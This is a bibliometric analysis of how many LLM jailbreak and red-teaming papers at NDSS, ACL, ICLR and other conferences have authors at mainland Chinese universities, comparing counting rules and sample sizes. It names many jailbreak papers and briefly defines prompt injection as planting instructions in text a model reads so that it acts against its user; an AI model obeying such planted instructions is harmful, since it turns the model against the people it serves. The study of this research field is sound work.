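China's base share may also differ between conferences because the China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's professional society for computing, rates international conferences and journals. *CCF评级AI方向整理*, an online summary of the AI ratings, lists NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and ACL in class A, the top class, and EMNLP in class B. China University of Petroleum (2025) circulates a list of submission deadlines grouped by CCF class, with the security conference NDSS in class A.

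Leiphone notes that Chinese universities use the ratings in promotions and performance reviews. According to *姚期智领衔、首度亮相WAIC的学术平台，为何刚出道就对标A类论文* (Jin, 2026), Tencent, SenseTime and other companies agreed to treat a student's first-author paper at a new Chinese AI conference like a class A paper when hiring. These incentives should lead researchers to prefer class A conferences, which would raise China's share of all papers there, including jailbreak papers.

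Submissions to IJCAI in 2026 are weak evidence of how much the CCF's ratings influence where Chinese researchers submit, because they were due before the CCF moved the conference from class A to class B. IJCAI's *Important Dates* gives 19 January 2026 as the deadline for full papers, and the new edition of the ratings dates from March, according to NeverGpDzy (2026), in *CCF Recommended International Academic Conferences and Journals, 7th Edition (Updated March 2026)*. Leiphone concludes that people may have overestimated the influence of the ratings, since Chinese researchers still submitted more than 4,000 papers. Those researchers may have heard rumours of the change, but IJCAI was still officially in class A when they submitted.

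Leiphone also gives no 2025 figure for China, so it is unclear whether Chinese submissions rose or fell. Comparisons between years are further complicated by IJCAI's fees, since in 2026 it charged authors $100 for each paper after their first. Submissions to IJCAI 2027 will be the first made with the new rating in force.

If ratings attract Chinese papers on every topic equally, they raise both the jailbreak share and the base share at a conference and leave the ratio between them unchanged. They can still distort a total across conferences. Multiplying the number of jailbreak papers at each conference in each year by China's base share there, then adding up the results, corrects for this. With 60 jailbreak papers at a conference where the base share is 50% and 40 at one where it is 30%, the expected Chinese total is 42, and only a count clearly above that would be evidence of specialisation.

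## Jailbreak papers at the security conferences

Six NDSS papers from 2024 to 2026 match the title rule, meaning that they study language models and have "jailbreak" or "red team" in the title. All six have at least one author at a mainland Chinese university. This direct count puts the Chinese share far above any of the published figures, but it covers only six papers.

| Conference and year | Papers accepted | Matching papers | With a mainland university author | Share |
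|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDSS 2023 | – | not counted | – | – |
| NDSS 2024 | 140 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| NDSS 2025 | 211 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| NDSS 2026 | 265 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| USENIX Security 2023–2026 | – | not counted | – | – |
| CCS 2023–2026 | – | not counted | – | – |
| IEEE Security and Privacy 2023–2026 | – | not counted | – | – |

The count covers every title on the NDSS lists for 2024, 2025 and 2026. It leaves out NDSS 2023 and all four years of the other three conferences, and the table has no estimates for them.

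### The six bylines

The 2024 paper is *MASTERKEY*, by Deng, Liu and colleagues. The other five are on the NDSS Symposium's 2026 list, which gives an affiliation for nearly every author.

| Paper | Year | Affiliations in author order (number of consecutive authors) |
|---|---|---|
| *MASTERKEY* | 2024 | Nanyang Technological University (2), New South Wales (1), Huazhong (1), Virginia Tech (1), Nanyang (1), Huazhong (1), Nanyang (2) |
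| *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* | 2026 | Zhejiang (1), Chicago (1), Alibaba (2), Zhejiang (1), Alibaba (1), Zhejiang (2) |
| *Beyond Jailbreak* | 2026 | Tsinghua (4), National University of Defense Technology (2), TrustAI (1) |
| *Bleeding Pathways* | 2026 | Chinese Academy of Sciences and its university (2), Ant Group (1), Chinese Academy of Sciences and its university (2) |
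| *DUALBREACH* | 2026 | Zhejiang (8) |
| *Odysseus* | 2026 | Southeast University (2), Nanyang (3) |

Two of the papers have only mainland authors. *DUALBREACH* comes entirely from Zhejiang University. *Bleeding Pathways* has one author at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and four who list both a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. It counts as a university paper only because those four list the university.

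The other four have authors both inside and outside mainland China, in very different proportions. *A Causal Perspective* has only one author outside the mainland, at the University of Chicago. *Beyond Jailbreak* also has only one, at TrustAI, if that company is based in Singapore, as the "Pte. Ltd." in its name suggests. *Odysseus* has five authors, three of them at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

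*MASTERKEY* has the smallest share of authors at Chinese institutions of the six papers. Five of its nine authors are at Nanyang, and only the fourth and seventh are at a mainland institution, Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan. Whole counting still gives China full credit for the paper, though other methods would give it little or none.

*MASTERKEY* is also easy to misclassify. The NDSS Symposium's 2024 list shortens long bylines, and it cuts this paper's after the third author, just before the first one from Huazhong. Anyone relying on the list would conclude that the paper had no authors from Chinese universities and put the 2024 share at 0% instead of 100%. The affiliations in the table above come from the paper's first page.

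The same list shortens long titles, which could hide the word "jailbreak". In four of the six matching titles, the word appears only after a colon. But only one of the shortened titles for 2024 mentions language models in what remains, so the count for that year is probably complete.

### Compared with NDSS as a whole

Bylines put China's share of all NDSS papers, not only those on jailbreaking, at 37% in 2025, when 79 of the 211 papers on the NDSS Symposium's list had at least one author from a mainland university. In 2026 the share was 46%, or about 123 of 265 papers.

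All five jailbreak papers at NDSS 2026 have an author from a mainland Chinese university, compared with 46% of the conference's papers overall, which gives a specialisation ratio of about 2.2. The share is also 46% among papers with "LLM" or "language model" in the title (17 of 37), so a general Chinese lead in language-model research at the conference doesn't explain the difference.

Chance is a possible explanation, though not a very likely one. If each of the five papers had a 46% chance of having a mainland university author, all five would have one about 2% of the time. This assumes the papers are independent, but Kui Ren of Zhejiang University is an author of both *A Causal Perspective* and *DUALBREACH*. Counting those two as one paper leaves four out of four, which would happen by chance a little under 5% of the time.

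### A wider definition lowers the share

The title rule leaves out papers on closely related problems. The nearest is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material a model will read, such as a web page, to make the model act against its user's wishes. A jailbreak is usually an attempt by the user to get around the developer's rules.

Three papers at NDSS 2026 have "prompt injection" in the title. One is a defence from Zhejiang University. Another has four authors at Huazhong and one each at Duke and Lehigh universities in the United States. The third, *ObliInjection*, comes from Duke alone and is the first paper in the count without a mainland author.

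Two more papers seem to be about jailbreaking, although their titles contain none of these terms. *NeuroStrike*, from the Technical University of Darmstadt, the University of Zagreb and Radboud University, is about attacks on "aligned" models, which are trained to behave as their developers intend. *Q-MLLM*, from Singapore Management University, is about protecting models that handle images as well as text.

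A still looser definition, which would include studies of what chatbots refuse or allow whether or not anyone is attacking them, adds three papers. One is on content moderation around the world, from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics and the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. Another is on censorship in Chinese chatbots, from the University of Michigan and the University of California, Berkeley. The third is on safety risks in AI character platforms, and all its authors are at the Guangzhou campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, which is hard to classify as either a mainland or a Hong Kong institution.

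| Definition, NDSS 2026 | Papers | With a mainland university author | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title rule | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Plus "prompt injection" in the title | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| Plus *NeuroStrike* and *Q-MLLM* | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Plus studies of what chatbots refuse or allow | 13 | 7 or 8 | 54% or 62% |

Each step brings the Chinese share closer to the 46% for the whole conference. With ten papers, the specialisation ratio falls to about 1.5, and chance becomes a much better explanation. If each paper had a 46% chance of having an author from a mainland university, at least seven of the ten would have one about 12% of the time.

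At NDSS 2026, the wording of the title rule raises China's share. Only two of the five papers that the first two steps add have a mainland university author. The 100% therefore depends on the rule's wording as well as on who does the research. The effect could easily be different at another conference.

A stricter definition makes no difference. *Beyond Jailbreak* matches the rule, but its full title is about risks from the unclear limits of what AI applications are meant to do. A careful reader might therefore exclude it, which would leave China with four out of four papers.

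No 2025 paper meets the rule, so there is no share to calculate for that year. *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models* is clearly close to the subject, but its title contains neither of the rule's words. Five of its six authors are at Tsinghua University and the sixth is at the Guangzhou campus. Including it would make the 2025 share one out of one.

### What such small yearly totals can show

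The number of matching papers at NDSS went from one in 2024 to none in 2025 to five in 2026. Some of that increase reflects the growth of the conference, which accepted nearly twice as many papers in 2026 as in 2024. If the six papers had been scattered at random across the three years' lists, at least five would have landed in 2026 about 6% of the time. Jailbreaking probably did become a more common subject at NDSS, but one more matching paper in 2024 or 2025 would have noticeably weakened the evidence.

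The yearly totals give almost no information about a trend in China's share. It was 100% in both 2024 and 2026. In 2025 there was no share to measure, which is different from a share of 0%. The 2024 figure depends entirely on *MASTERKEY*'s two Huazhong authors. Without them, China's share would appear to rise from 0% in 2024 to 100% in 2026.

Even five out of five gives only a rough estimate of the underlying share. If that share were 48%, all five jailbreak papers at a conference would still be Chinese about one time in 40. The 95% confidence interval for 2026 therefore runs from about 48% to 100%. The single paper in 2024 is compatible with almost any share.

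Detecting a trend would take far more papers. If China's true share rose from 40% to 60% between two years, a count would need about 95 matching papers in each year to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. NDSS has had six such papers in three years. Combining years or conferences would help, but it would hide any change within the combined group.

The base share is easier to follow because it covers hundreds of papers a year, but its rise from 37% to 46% is only just larger than chance would normally produce. Part of the rise may also come from how authors list their affiliations. At NDSS 2025, eight papers have authors at the Chinese Academy of Sciences but none at a mainland university. NDSS 2026 appears to have no such papers, because the academy's researchers there also list its university or have co-authors at another one. Counting the eight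 papers would raise the 2025 share to 41% and roughly halve the increase.

The year of a conference is also later than the year of the research. ConfIDent's *NDSS 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of academic conferences, gives the deadline for papers as 28 June 2023, eight months before the meeting opened. NDSS 2023 began on 27 February 2023, according to dblp's *30th NDSS 2023*. If its deadline was similarly early, researchers submitted their papers before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A paper on jailbreaking chatbots would be surprising there, but only checking the list of papers would confirm that there were none.

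### The other three conferences

The six NDSS papers do not establish China's share at the other three security conferences. Suppose those three had 30 matching papers between them. If ten had a mainland university author, China's share across all four conferences would be 16 out of 36, or 44%. If 25 did, it would be 31 out of 36, or 86%.

USENIX Security should be the easiest of the three to add, since USENIX prints affiliations beside the authors' names. The main risk is counting only part of a year, because USENIX publishes separate lists of accepted papers for different submission deadlines. The 2023 conference had three deadlines, and the 2026 conference has two.

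CCS lists affiliations less consistently. The 2024 list from ACM SIGSAC, the professional group that runs the conference, includes them, but the group's 2023 table of contents gives only authors' names. For the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, dblp's *45th SP 2024* also gives only names. Lists without affiliations are enough to apply the title rule, but the affiliations then have to come from the first page of each matching paper.

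A wider definition could matter at these conferences too. For USENIX Security 2025, dblp lists a paper on a hidden weakness in the "refusal boundaries" of aligned models. The title rule would exclude it, even though a jailbreak is an attempt to overcome refusal.

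## Jailbreak papers at the machine learning and language-processing conferences

The machine-learning and language-processing conferences publish far more jailbreak papers than NDSS, so they will largely determine the overall Chinese share. At least ten papers at ICLR 2026 match the title rule, compared with six in three years of NDSS. If ACL and ICLR had 100 matching papers between them and 45 had a mainland university author, adding all six NDSS papers would raise the share only from 45% to 48%.

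No one appears to have checked the affiliations on a representative sample of these papers, so the Chinese share at either conference has not been measured. There is only a partial count of titles.

| List | Papers | Titles checked | Matching titles | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2025, short papers | 97 | 97 | 0 | undefined |
| ACL 2025, long papers | 1,602 | 36, plus searches | at least 3 | not measured |
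| ACL 2025, Findings | 1,392 | 94 | at least 4 | not measured |
| ICLR 2026 | 5,357 | 294, plus searches | at least 10 | not measured |

The share at ACL 2025 must be lower than the 100% at NDSS, because *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) matches the rule and comes from CISPA, a German research centre for information security.

### What the public records contain

The record for *JailbreakRadar* in the ACL Anthology, ACL's free online archive of its papers, gives the title, authors, editors and page numbers, but no affiliations. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, has a dataset of ACL 2025 papers that adds abstracts and arXiv numbers. Its ICML 2026 dataset also has keywords and subject areas, but neither dataset includes affiliations. Paper Copilot's *ACL 2025 Venue Overview*, a page of conference statistics, has headings for affiliations and countries but no data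 under them.

ICLR's records are similar. The conference's own list of 2026 papers shows titles, and *ICLR.2026* on papers.cool, a site for browsing papers, adds authors' names and abstracts. These records are awkward to use. *ICLR 2026* by ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, lists papers by the network's members. ELLIS took its data from Paper Copilot because conferences don't consistently provide their own lists, and it warns that some papers may be missing. It also had to match authors by name, since the records rarely include ORCID numbers, which identify individual researchers.

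Authors' names don't reliably show where they work. Paper Copilot credits 45 papers at ACL 2025 to "Min Zhang", almost twice as many as to the next name, and 20 to "Yang Liu". Both names are common, so each total may combine several people. One Yang Liu, on ACL's organising committee, works at Microsoft. Some names are also garbled. *Better Red Teaming via Searching with Large Language Model*, a matching Findings paper, has an author who appears in the contents list as "Jianwentian Jianwentian", which looks like an account name. Names are even less reliable for guessing the country, since *JailbreakRadar* lists mostly Chinese names but comes from outside China.

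The remaining sources for an author's affiliation are the paper's first page and the author's OpenReview profile. Profiles can list past positions with dates, but only if authors keep them up to date, so the first page is the better source.

Reading first pages by hand is practical for a few dozen papers but not for several thousand. Software could make a full count feasible. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) used software to extract the reference lists of 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP in 2024 and 2025, looking for citations of works that don't exist. A similar program could extract affiliations, though someone would have to check the results. One tool they tried often missed references when a list continued onto another page.

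### ACL 2025

*Now available* (Post, 2025), the Anthology's announcement, lists 1,603 long papers and 98 short ones, two more in total than the 1,699 papers that the main conference accepted. The most likely explanation is that the Anthology counts the introductory pages of each volume as a paper. Excluding those pages leaves 1,602 long papers and 97 short ones.

No title on ACL's list of short papers matches the rule. The closest is about trade-offs between knowledge and safety when combining models. None of the first 36 long papers matches either, but searches found three elsewhere in the volume: *JailbreakRadar*, *Jailbreaking?* by Zheng, Zeng and colleagues (2025), and *Guiding not Forcing* (2025). There are probably many more. A text search of the Hugging Face dataset would find them quickly, and most of the work would then be reading the affiliations.

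### What Findings adds

Findings publishes papers that pass review but don't get a place in the main conference. Reviewers assess papers for both through a shared service called ACL Rolling Review, and authors then decide whether to commit their papers to the conference. Authors committed 5,501 of the 8,360 papers submitted for ACL 2025. The main conference accepted 20.3% of the original submissions and Findings another 16.7%, so including Findings nearly doubles the number of papers without adding unreviewed work.

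It would also add a substantial number of jailbreak papers. In a run of 94 consecutive titles from ACL's Findings list, four match the rule:

- *Better Red Teaming via Searching with Large Language Model*
- *QueryAttack: Jailbreaking Aligned Large Language Models Using Structured Non-natural Query Language*
- *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Really Reduce Harmfulness from Jailbreaking?*
- *CAVGAN: Unifying Jailbreak and Defense of LLMs via Generative Adversarial Attacks*, whose title continues after these words

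If the rest of the volume has the same proportion, Findings contains about 60 matching papers. Four matches are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% interval runs from about 16 to 147. The estimate also assumes that the 94 titles are typical of the volume. They were taken from one part of the list rather than at fixed intervals, but the list doesn't seem to group papers by subject, so this is probably a minor problem.

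Including Findings changes the Chinese share only if Findings and the main conference have different shares. Suppose the main conference has 30 matching papers, 15 of them with a mainland university author, and Findings has 60, 36 of them with one. The share is then 50% without Findings and 57% with it. If Findings had the same share as the main conference, including it would only make the estimate more precise. No published figures show whether the shares differ.

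Findings can also distort comparisons between years because its size relative to the main conference varies. The numbers below are from Sakai and colleagues, who count five fewer Findings papers for ACL 2025 than ACL itself reports.

| Conference | Main papers | Findings papers | Findings as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAACL 2024 | 562 | 296 | 34% |
| ACL 2024 | 941 | 975 | 51% |
| EMNLP 2024 | 1,268 | 1,003 | 44% |
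| NAACL 2025 | 718 | 474 | 40% |
| ACL 2025 | 1,699 | 1,387 | 45% |
| EMNLP 2025 | 1,809 | 1,405 | 44% |

From 2024 to 2025, the number of papers at ACL's main conference grew by 81%, but the total for the main conference and Findings grew by 61%. A count of jailbreak papers in the main conference alone could therefore rise partly because the organisers put a larger share of accepted papers there. It seems best to count main conference and Findings papers and report them separately.

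### ICLR 2026

Only one of the first 294 titles on ICLR's list matches the rule: *Auto-RT: Automatic Jailbreak Strategy Exploration for Red-Teaming Large Language Models*. At that rate, the whole conference would have about 18 matching papers, but the estimate rests on a single match, and the upper end of its 95% interval is about 100.

Other lists raise the minimum to ten. Paper Notes, a website that summarises conference papers, lists 185 ICLR 2026 papers alphabetically under *LLM Safety*. Seven of the first 40 titles match, including *Auto-RT*. The other three matching papers are *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell et al., 2026), *JALMBench* (Peng et al., 2026), and *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, which appears in the ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers.

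If the rate of seven in 40 held for all 185 titles, about 32 would match. This estimate is unreliable because the list is alphabetical and the first 40 titles run only from A to D. Titles that begin with "Jailbreak" or "Red-teaming" come later, so 32 may well be too low. The list also isn't an official record of ICLR's safety papers. It includes *Converge Faster, Talk Less*, which is about training models across many devices with little communication and has no obvious connection to safety. At least ten papers match, and a few dozen is a reasonable guess.

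Going by the summaries in Paper Notes, the title rule misses at least four jailbreak papers among the other 33. *ARMOR* and *DiffuGuard*, for example, are about defences, but neither has "jailbreak" or "red team" in its title. The rule therefore finds at most seven of 11 jailbreak papers in this part of the list. At NDSS 2026, similar omissions raised China's share.

Jailbreak titles seem to be more common at ACL than at ICLR. They make up 4.3% of the ACL Findings titles checked and 0.3% of the ICLR ones. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. A difference is to be expected, since ACL is mostly about language while ICLR also covers robotics, computer vision and the theory of learning. But ICLR is so large that it could still have about as many jailbreak papers as ACL's main conference.

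### What a sample of 20 would show

Measuring the Chinese share would require finding all the papers with matching titles and reading the affiliations on all of them or on a sample. If ACL had 120 matching papers, including Findings, a researcher could get a sample of 20 by listing them in Anthology order, picking one of the first six at random and then taking every sixth paper. For ICLR, submission number would be a better order than the website's list, which visitors can shuffle.

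A sample of well-known papers would probably understate China's share. Such papers tend to be highly cited, and in both of the wider fields that ETO measures, the most cited papers are more often American.

Suppose 10 of the 20 papers have at least one author at a mainland Chinese university. The estimated share is then 50%, with a 95% interval from 27% to 73%. If the true share were 27%, a sample of 20 would contain ten or more such papers 2.5% of the time, and if it were 73%, the sample would contain ten or fewer just as often. With 50 out of 100 papers, the interval would still run from 40% to 60%.

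These figures assume that there are many more matching papers than the sample contains. If ICLR has only 40 matching papers and someone reads 20 of them, the interval for the conference's share narrows to about 34% to 66%, because only the other 20 are uncertain. Reading all 40 removes the sampling error, which is probably worth the extra hour or two.

A sample of 20 jailbreak papers would be enough to show whether ACL resembles NDSS, where every matching paper has a mainland author. It would be much less useful for showing whether Chinese researchers specialise in jailbreaks, because about half of all authors at ACL 2025 are in China, so a jailbreak share of 50% or 60% would be unremarkable. Even 15 papers out of 20 would give a confidence interval of 51% to 91%, with the lower end only just above China's share of all authors. At ICLR, 11 to 14 papers out of 20 would be needed for the interval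 to lie above China's share of all papers, which is between 28% and 44% depending on the counting method.

Comparing the two conferences would be harder still. If 10 of 20 papers at ACL and 6 of 20 at ICLR had a mainland author, the gap would be 20 percentage points, but the confidence interval would run from about 10 points higher at ICLR to 50 points higher at ACL. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 50% and 30% would require about 90 papers from each conference, and ICLR 2026 may not have that many jailbreak papers.

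The affiliations for a few papers are easy to find, but they can't replace a sample. The slides for *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an ICML paper, list Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the University of Melbourne. The paper counts as Chinese under whole counting because of Tsinghua. The slides don't match authors to institutions, so they don't show whether the first or last author is at Tsinghua. Recording the first and last authors' affiliations while reading the papers themselves would take almost no extra time and make it possible to compare counting rules.

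### Counts at NeurIPS, ICML and EMNLP

There is no count of jailbreak papers by country for NeurIPS, ICML or EMNLP, and the closest figures cover language-model safety more broadly. Paper Notes, a site that summarises papers, lists 80 safety papers from NeurIPS 2025, 185 from ICLR 2026 and 115 from ACL 2026. These figures depend on which papers the site has summarised, and they include other subjects, such as watermarking (marking a model's output so that others can identify it) and removing particular knowledge from a model. Paper Notes doesn't break them down by country.

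The closest thing to a count of jailbreak papers alone is a dataset of 258 from 2022 to 2024, which Fang and colleagues cite from *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, a 2026 study by Chu and others. They describe the dataset as "curated", so it may not include every jailbreak paper from those years, and they don't break it down by conference or country. They also cite an estimate of about 50,000 papers on language-model safety in the first two years after ChatGPT's release. The 258 would be about 0.5% of those, far below the seven in 40 (17.5%) on the Paper Notes list, probably because the definitions of safety and the methods of collecting papers differ so much.

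Waseda University has a list of 2,806 arXiv papers from across adversarial machine learning, dated from mid-September 2025 to the start of September 2026. It continues a list by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, using a classifier trained on his earlier choices. The list is a useful sign of how active the field is, but it includes attacks on every kind of model and doesn't show which papers conferences accepted.

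By July 2026, jailbreaking had also become prominent enough for ICML to name a session of talks after it, *Oral 3F AI Safety & Jailbreaks*, which opened with *Jailbreak Foundry*. ICML's 2026 papers are probably the easiest place to extend the count of the Chinese share, since the Hugging Face dataset already has titles, abstracts and submission numbers. Someone still has to read the affiliations, as with ACL and ICLR.

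## How the share depends on which authors are credited

All six matching papers at NDSS have an author at a mainland Chinese university, but only three have a last author at one. In computer science, the last author is often the head of the research group. China's share of these papers is therefore 100% under whole counting, which measures only participation, and 50% when counted by who probably led the work.

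### The rules

First-author counting credits a paper only to the first author's affiliation, and last-author counting only to the last author's. Corresponding-author counting credits it to the affiliation of the author who handles correspondence.

Fractional counting makes each paper worth one point, divides the point equally among the authors, and then divides each author's part equally among that author's affiliations:

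credit for a paper = (1 ÷ number of authors) × the sum, over all authors, of (the author's mainland university affiliations ÷ all the author's affiliations)

share = total credit ÷ number of papers

On a paper with five authors, one who lists both a mainland university and a company brings the university 0.1 points.

The point can also be divided equally among the addresses, organisations or countries on the byline. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, compare these methods with the one above, which they call author-level fractional counting. If nine of ten authors work at one organisation and the tenth at another, author-level counting divides the credit 0.9 to 0.1, while organisation-level counting divides it equally. Waltman and van Eck think the 0.9 to 0.1 split usually reflects the two organisations'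 contributions better, and they generally recommend dividing by author or by address.

Gauffriau (2020), in *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970–2018*, found 32 rules for assigning credit, 20 of which divide it according to the authors' positions on the byline. Harmonic counting, for example, gives the second author half as much as the first, the third author a third as much, and so on. Most of the 32 are little used, with only three appearing in four or more of the research evaluations that Gauffriau found.

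### An example with three papers

Suppose a conference has three jailbreak papers and every author has one affiliation.

| Paper | Authors | Authors at mainland universities | Whole | First author | Last author | Fractional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | All five | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 9 | Two, neither first nor last | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| C | 4 | Two, including the first but not the last | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
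| Mainland share | | | 100% | 67% | 33% | 57% |

Paper A counts the same under every rule, so the whole spread from 33% to 100% comes from the two papers with authors elsewhere.

Nine of the 18 authors, or 50%, are at mainland universities, compared with 57% under fractional counting. Paper B has half of all the authors, so it counts for more when each author is weighted equally. The 51% for ACL 2025 is a share of authors, so it isn't quite the right baseline for a fractional count of jailbreak papers.

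### The NDSS papers under each rule

Here are the six NDSS papers again, with the credit that mainland universities get under each rule.

| Paper | Year | Whole | First author | Last author | Fractional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MASTERKEY* | 2024 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| *A Causal Perspective* | 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| *Beyond Jailbreak* | 2026 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.86 |
| *Bleeding Pathways* | 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
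| *DUALBREACH* | 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| *Odysseus* | 2026 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Share, 2024 | | 100% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| Share, 2026 | | 100% | 100% | 60% | 63% |
| Share, all six papers | | 100% | 83% | 50% | 56% |

NDSS 2025 had no matching papers, and the other three security conferences have not been counted. USENIX Security has at least one match, *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) by Yu, Liu and colleagues. The citation on the first author's website lists six authors without affiliations, so the paper can't be credited under any rule until someone checks the affiliations on its first page.

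*MASTERKEY* does not count as a Chinese university paper under first-author or last-author counting, because both are at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. *Odysseus* and *Beyond Jailbreak* are excluded only under last-author counting, because *Odysseus* has a last author at Nanyang and *Beyond Jailbreak* has one at the company TrustAI.

Fractional counting gives mainland universities more than twice as much credit for *Beyond Jailbreak* as for *Odysseus*. All but one of the *Beyond Jailbreak* authors were from mainland universities.

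*Bleeding Pathways* gets only 0.40 credit under fractional counting, even though all its authors work in mainland China. The rest of the credit goes to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' research institute and Ant Group, which don't count as universities. If the institute counted as part of the university, the paper's credit would double to 0.80.

Partners inside China, like those abroad, therefore lower the universities' share. If TrustAI is in Singapore, authors outside the mainland account for about 63% of the credit that universities lose across the six papers when counting changes from whole to fractional. Alibaba, Ant Group and the academy's institute account for the rest. China as a country would then have a fractional share of 73%, compared with 56% for its universities.

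The version of fractional counting also matters with so few papers. Dividing each paper equally among its organisations lowers the universities' share from 56% to 51%, and harmonic counting raises it to 62%. The choice should matter less in a large sample. Waltman and van Eck found that author-level, address-level and organisation-level counting gave results within 1.5% of each other for all 25 countries they studied.

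### Whether China still specialises

The specialisation ratio needs a base that credits authors by the same rule as the jailbreaking share. According to the affiliations on the NDSS Symposium list, 112 of the 265 papers at NDSS 2026 have a first author at a mainland Chinese university, and 93 have a last author at one.

| NDSS 2026 | Whole | First author | Last author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all papers | 46% | 42% | 35% |
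| Share of the five title-rule papers | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Specialisation ratio | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Share of the ten papers in the wider definition | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Specialisation ratio | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The ten papers are the five title-rule papers, the three on prompt injection, *NeuroStrike* and *Q-MLLM*.

Counting only first authors slightly strengthens the evidence that Chinese universities specialise in jailbreaks, while counting only last authors makes it much weaker. If each of the five papers selected by the title rule had a 35% chance of having a last author at a mainland university, there would be about a 24% chance that at least three did. With the wider definition, China's share of last authors is close to its share for the conference as a whole. The evidence for specialisation at NDSS therefore comes mostly from participation and first authorship, and much less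 from last authorship.

Across the whole conference, 24 papers have a first author at a mainland university and a last author elsewhere, while only five have the reverse. In 17 of the 24, the last author is at a university abroad or in Hong Kong. This is probably because researchers at mainland universities often work with senior colleagues elsewhere, some of whom may be former supervisors. *Odysseus* fits this pattern.

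### Why country shares can add up to more than 100%

Whole counting gives every country on a byline full credit, so the countries' shares add up to the average number of countries per paper. Suppose a conference has 100 papers, of which 40 have authors only in China, 40 only in the United States and 20 in both. Each country has a 60% share, and the shares add up to 120%, or 1.2 countries per paper.

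If the 20 joint papers have equal numbers of authors from each country, fractional counting gives each country 50%. The ten-point difference is the proportion of papers that are joint (20%) multiplied by the average fraction of a joint paper credited to the other country (half). The difference would be 20 points with 40 joint papers, and every rule would give the same country shares if there were none.

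International co-authorship has become much more common, so the choice of rule matters more than it once did. According to Waltman and van Eck, 4.6% of Web of Science publications from 1981 had authors in more than one country, compared with 21.5% of those from 2010.

Joint papers can also make every country look specialised. Suppose only China and the United States publish in a field. Each writes about half of its 1,000 papers, and they almost never work together except on jailbreaks. Of ten jailbreak papers, four come only from China, four only from the United States and two from both. Under whole counting, each country has 60% of the jailbreak papers but only about 50% of the field, so both have a specialisation ratio of 1.2. Under fractional counting, with the joint papers divided equally, both ratios are 1.0.

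Waltman and van Eck describe the same problem with citations. In their example, country A has two papers of its own, with 3 and 6 citations, country B has one, with 1 citation, and they share a fourth paper with 10. The four papers average 5 citations. Under whole counting, A averages 6.3 and B averages 5.5, so both are above that average. Fractional counting gives A 5.6 and B 4.0.

Whole counting, also known as full counting, raises countries' average rate of highly cited papers because it counts papers from several countries once for each country, and those papers tend to have more citations. This effect is called the full counting bonus. In mathematics and computer science, it raised the average rate by 9.7% in 2009 and 2010, from 10% to about 11%. ETO's figures also use whole counting, so the 12.1% of Chinese attack articles that are highly cited is probably better compared with 11% or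 more than with the worldwide 10%, since the bonus across all fields had been growing.

### How much the rule changes China's measured share

For science as a whole, fractional counting has tended to help China relative to the United States. Waltman and van Eck compared the two rules on journal articles from 2009 and 2010. Address-level fractional counting reduced China's output by 12%, from 265,850 articles to 232,774, and American output by 16%, so China's output went from 38% to 40% of the American total. Output fell much more for some smaller countries that collaborate more, such as Switzerland, where it fell by 42%.

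These figures are old and cover journals rather than conferences. At ICLR 2026, dividing the credit for each paper lowered China's share much more than the American share. However, part of that difference probably came from partnerships between Chinese universities, which don't affect a count that gives each country full credit for a paper.

Recent counts of AI papers show the older pattern, perhaps too strongly. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) uses fractional counting and puts China at 35.9% of the world's AI publications in 2025 and the United States at 12.0%, a ratio of three to one. Poleg's whole count for the same year gives a ratio of about two to one. Both use OpenAlex data.

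The counting rule probably explains only part of this difference. If fractional counting reduced China's total by 12%, as it did in 2009 and 2010, it would have to reduce the American total by about 41% to raise the ratio from two to three. That is nearly the Swiss figure and far above the 16% for the United States in the older data. International co-authorship has probably increased since then, but the two counts also define AI differently. Poleg includes only articles mainly about AI, whereas Hung includes any publication tagged as AI or machine learning. Hung's figure for 2025 also can't cover the full year, because the paper dates from that year.

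### Which rule fits computer science

Whole counting is the right rule for finding how many jailbreak papers involve mainland universities. It is also the easiest to check, since one mainland affiliation is enough for a paper to count. But it counts a paper the same whether a mainland university's role was very small or very large. Long author lists make very small roles more common, because each additional author is another chance to include someone at a mainland university.

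The argument for first-author counting is that the first author usually did most of the work. In computer science, this is often a doctoral student who ran the experiments and wrote much of the paper. The length of the author list also doesn't affect the count. But the method assumes that author order reflects contribution, so it doesn't work where authors are listed alphabetically, as Waltman and van Eck point out. Some NDSS papers on cryptography seem to list authors this way. None of the six jailbreak papers does, so the problem affects the base more than the jailbreak share.

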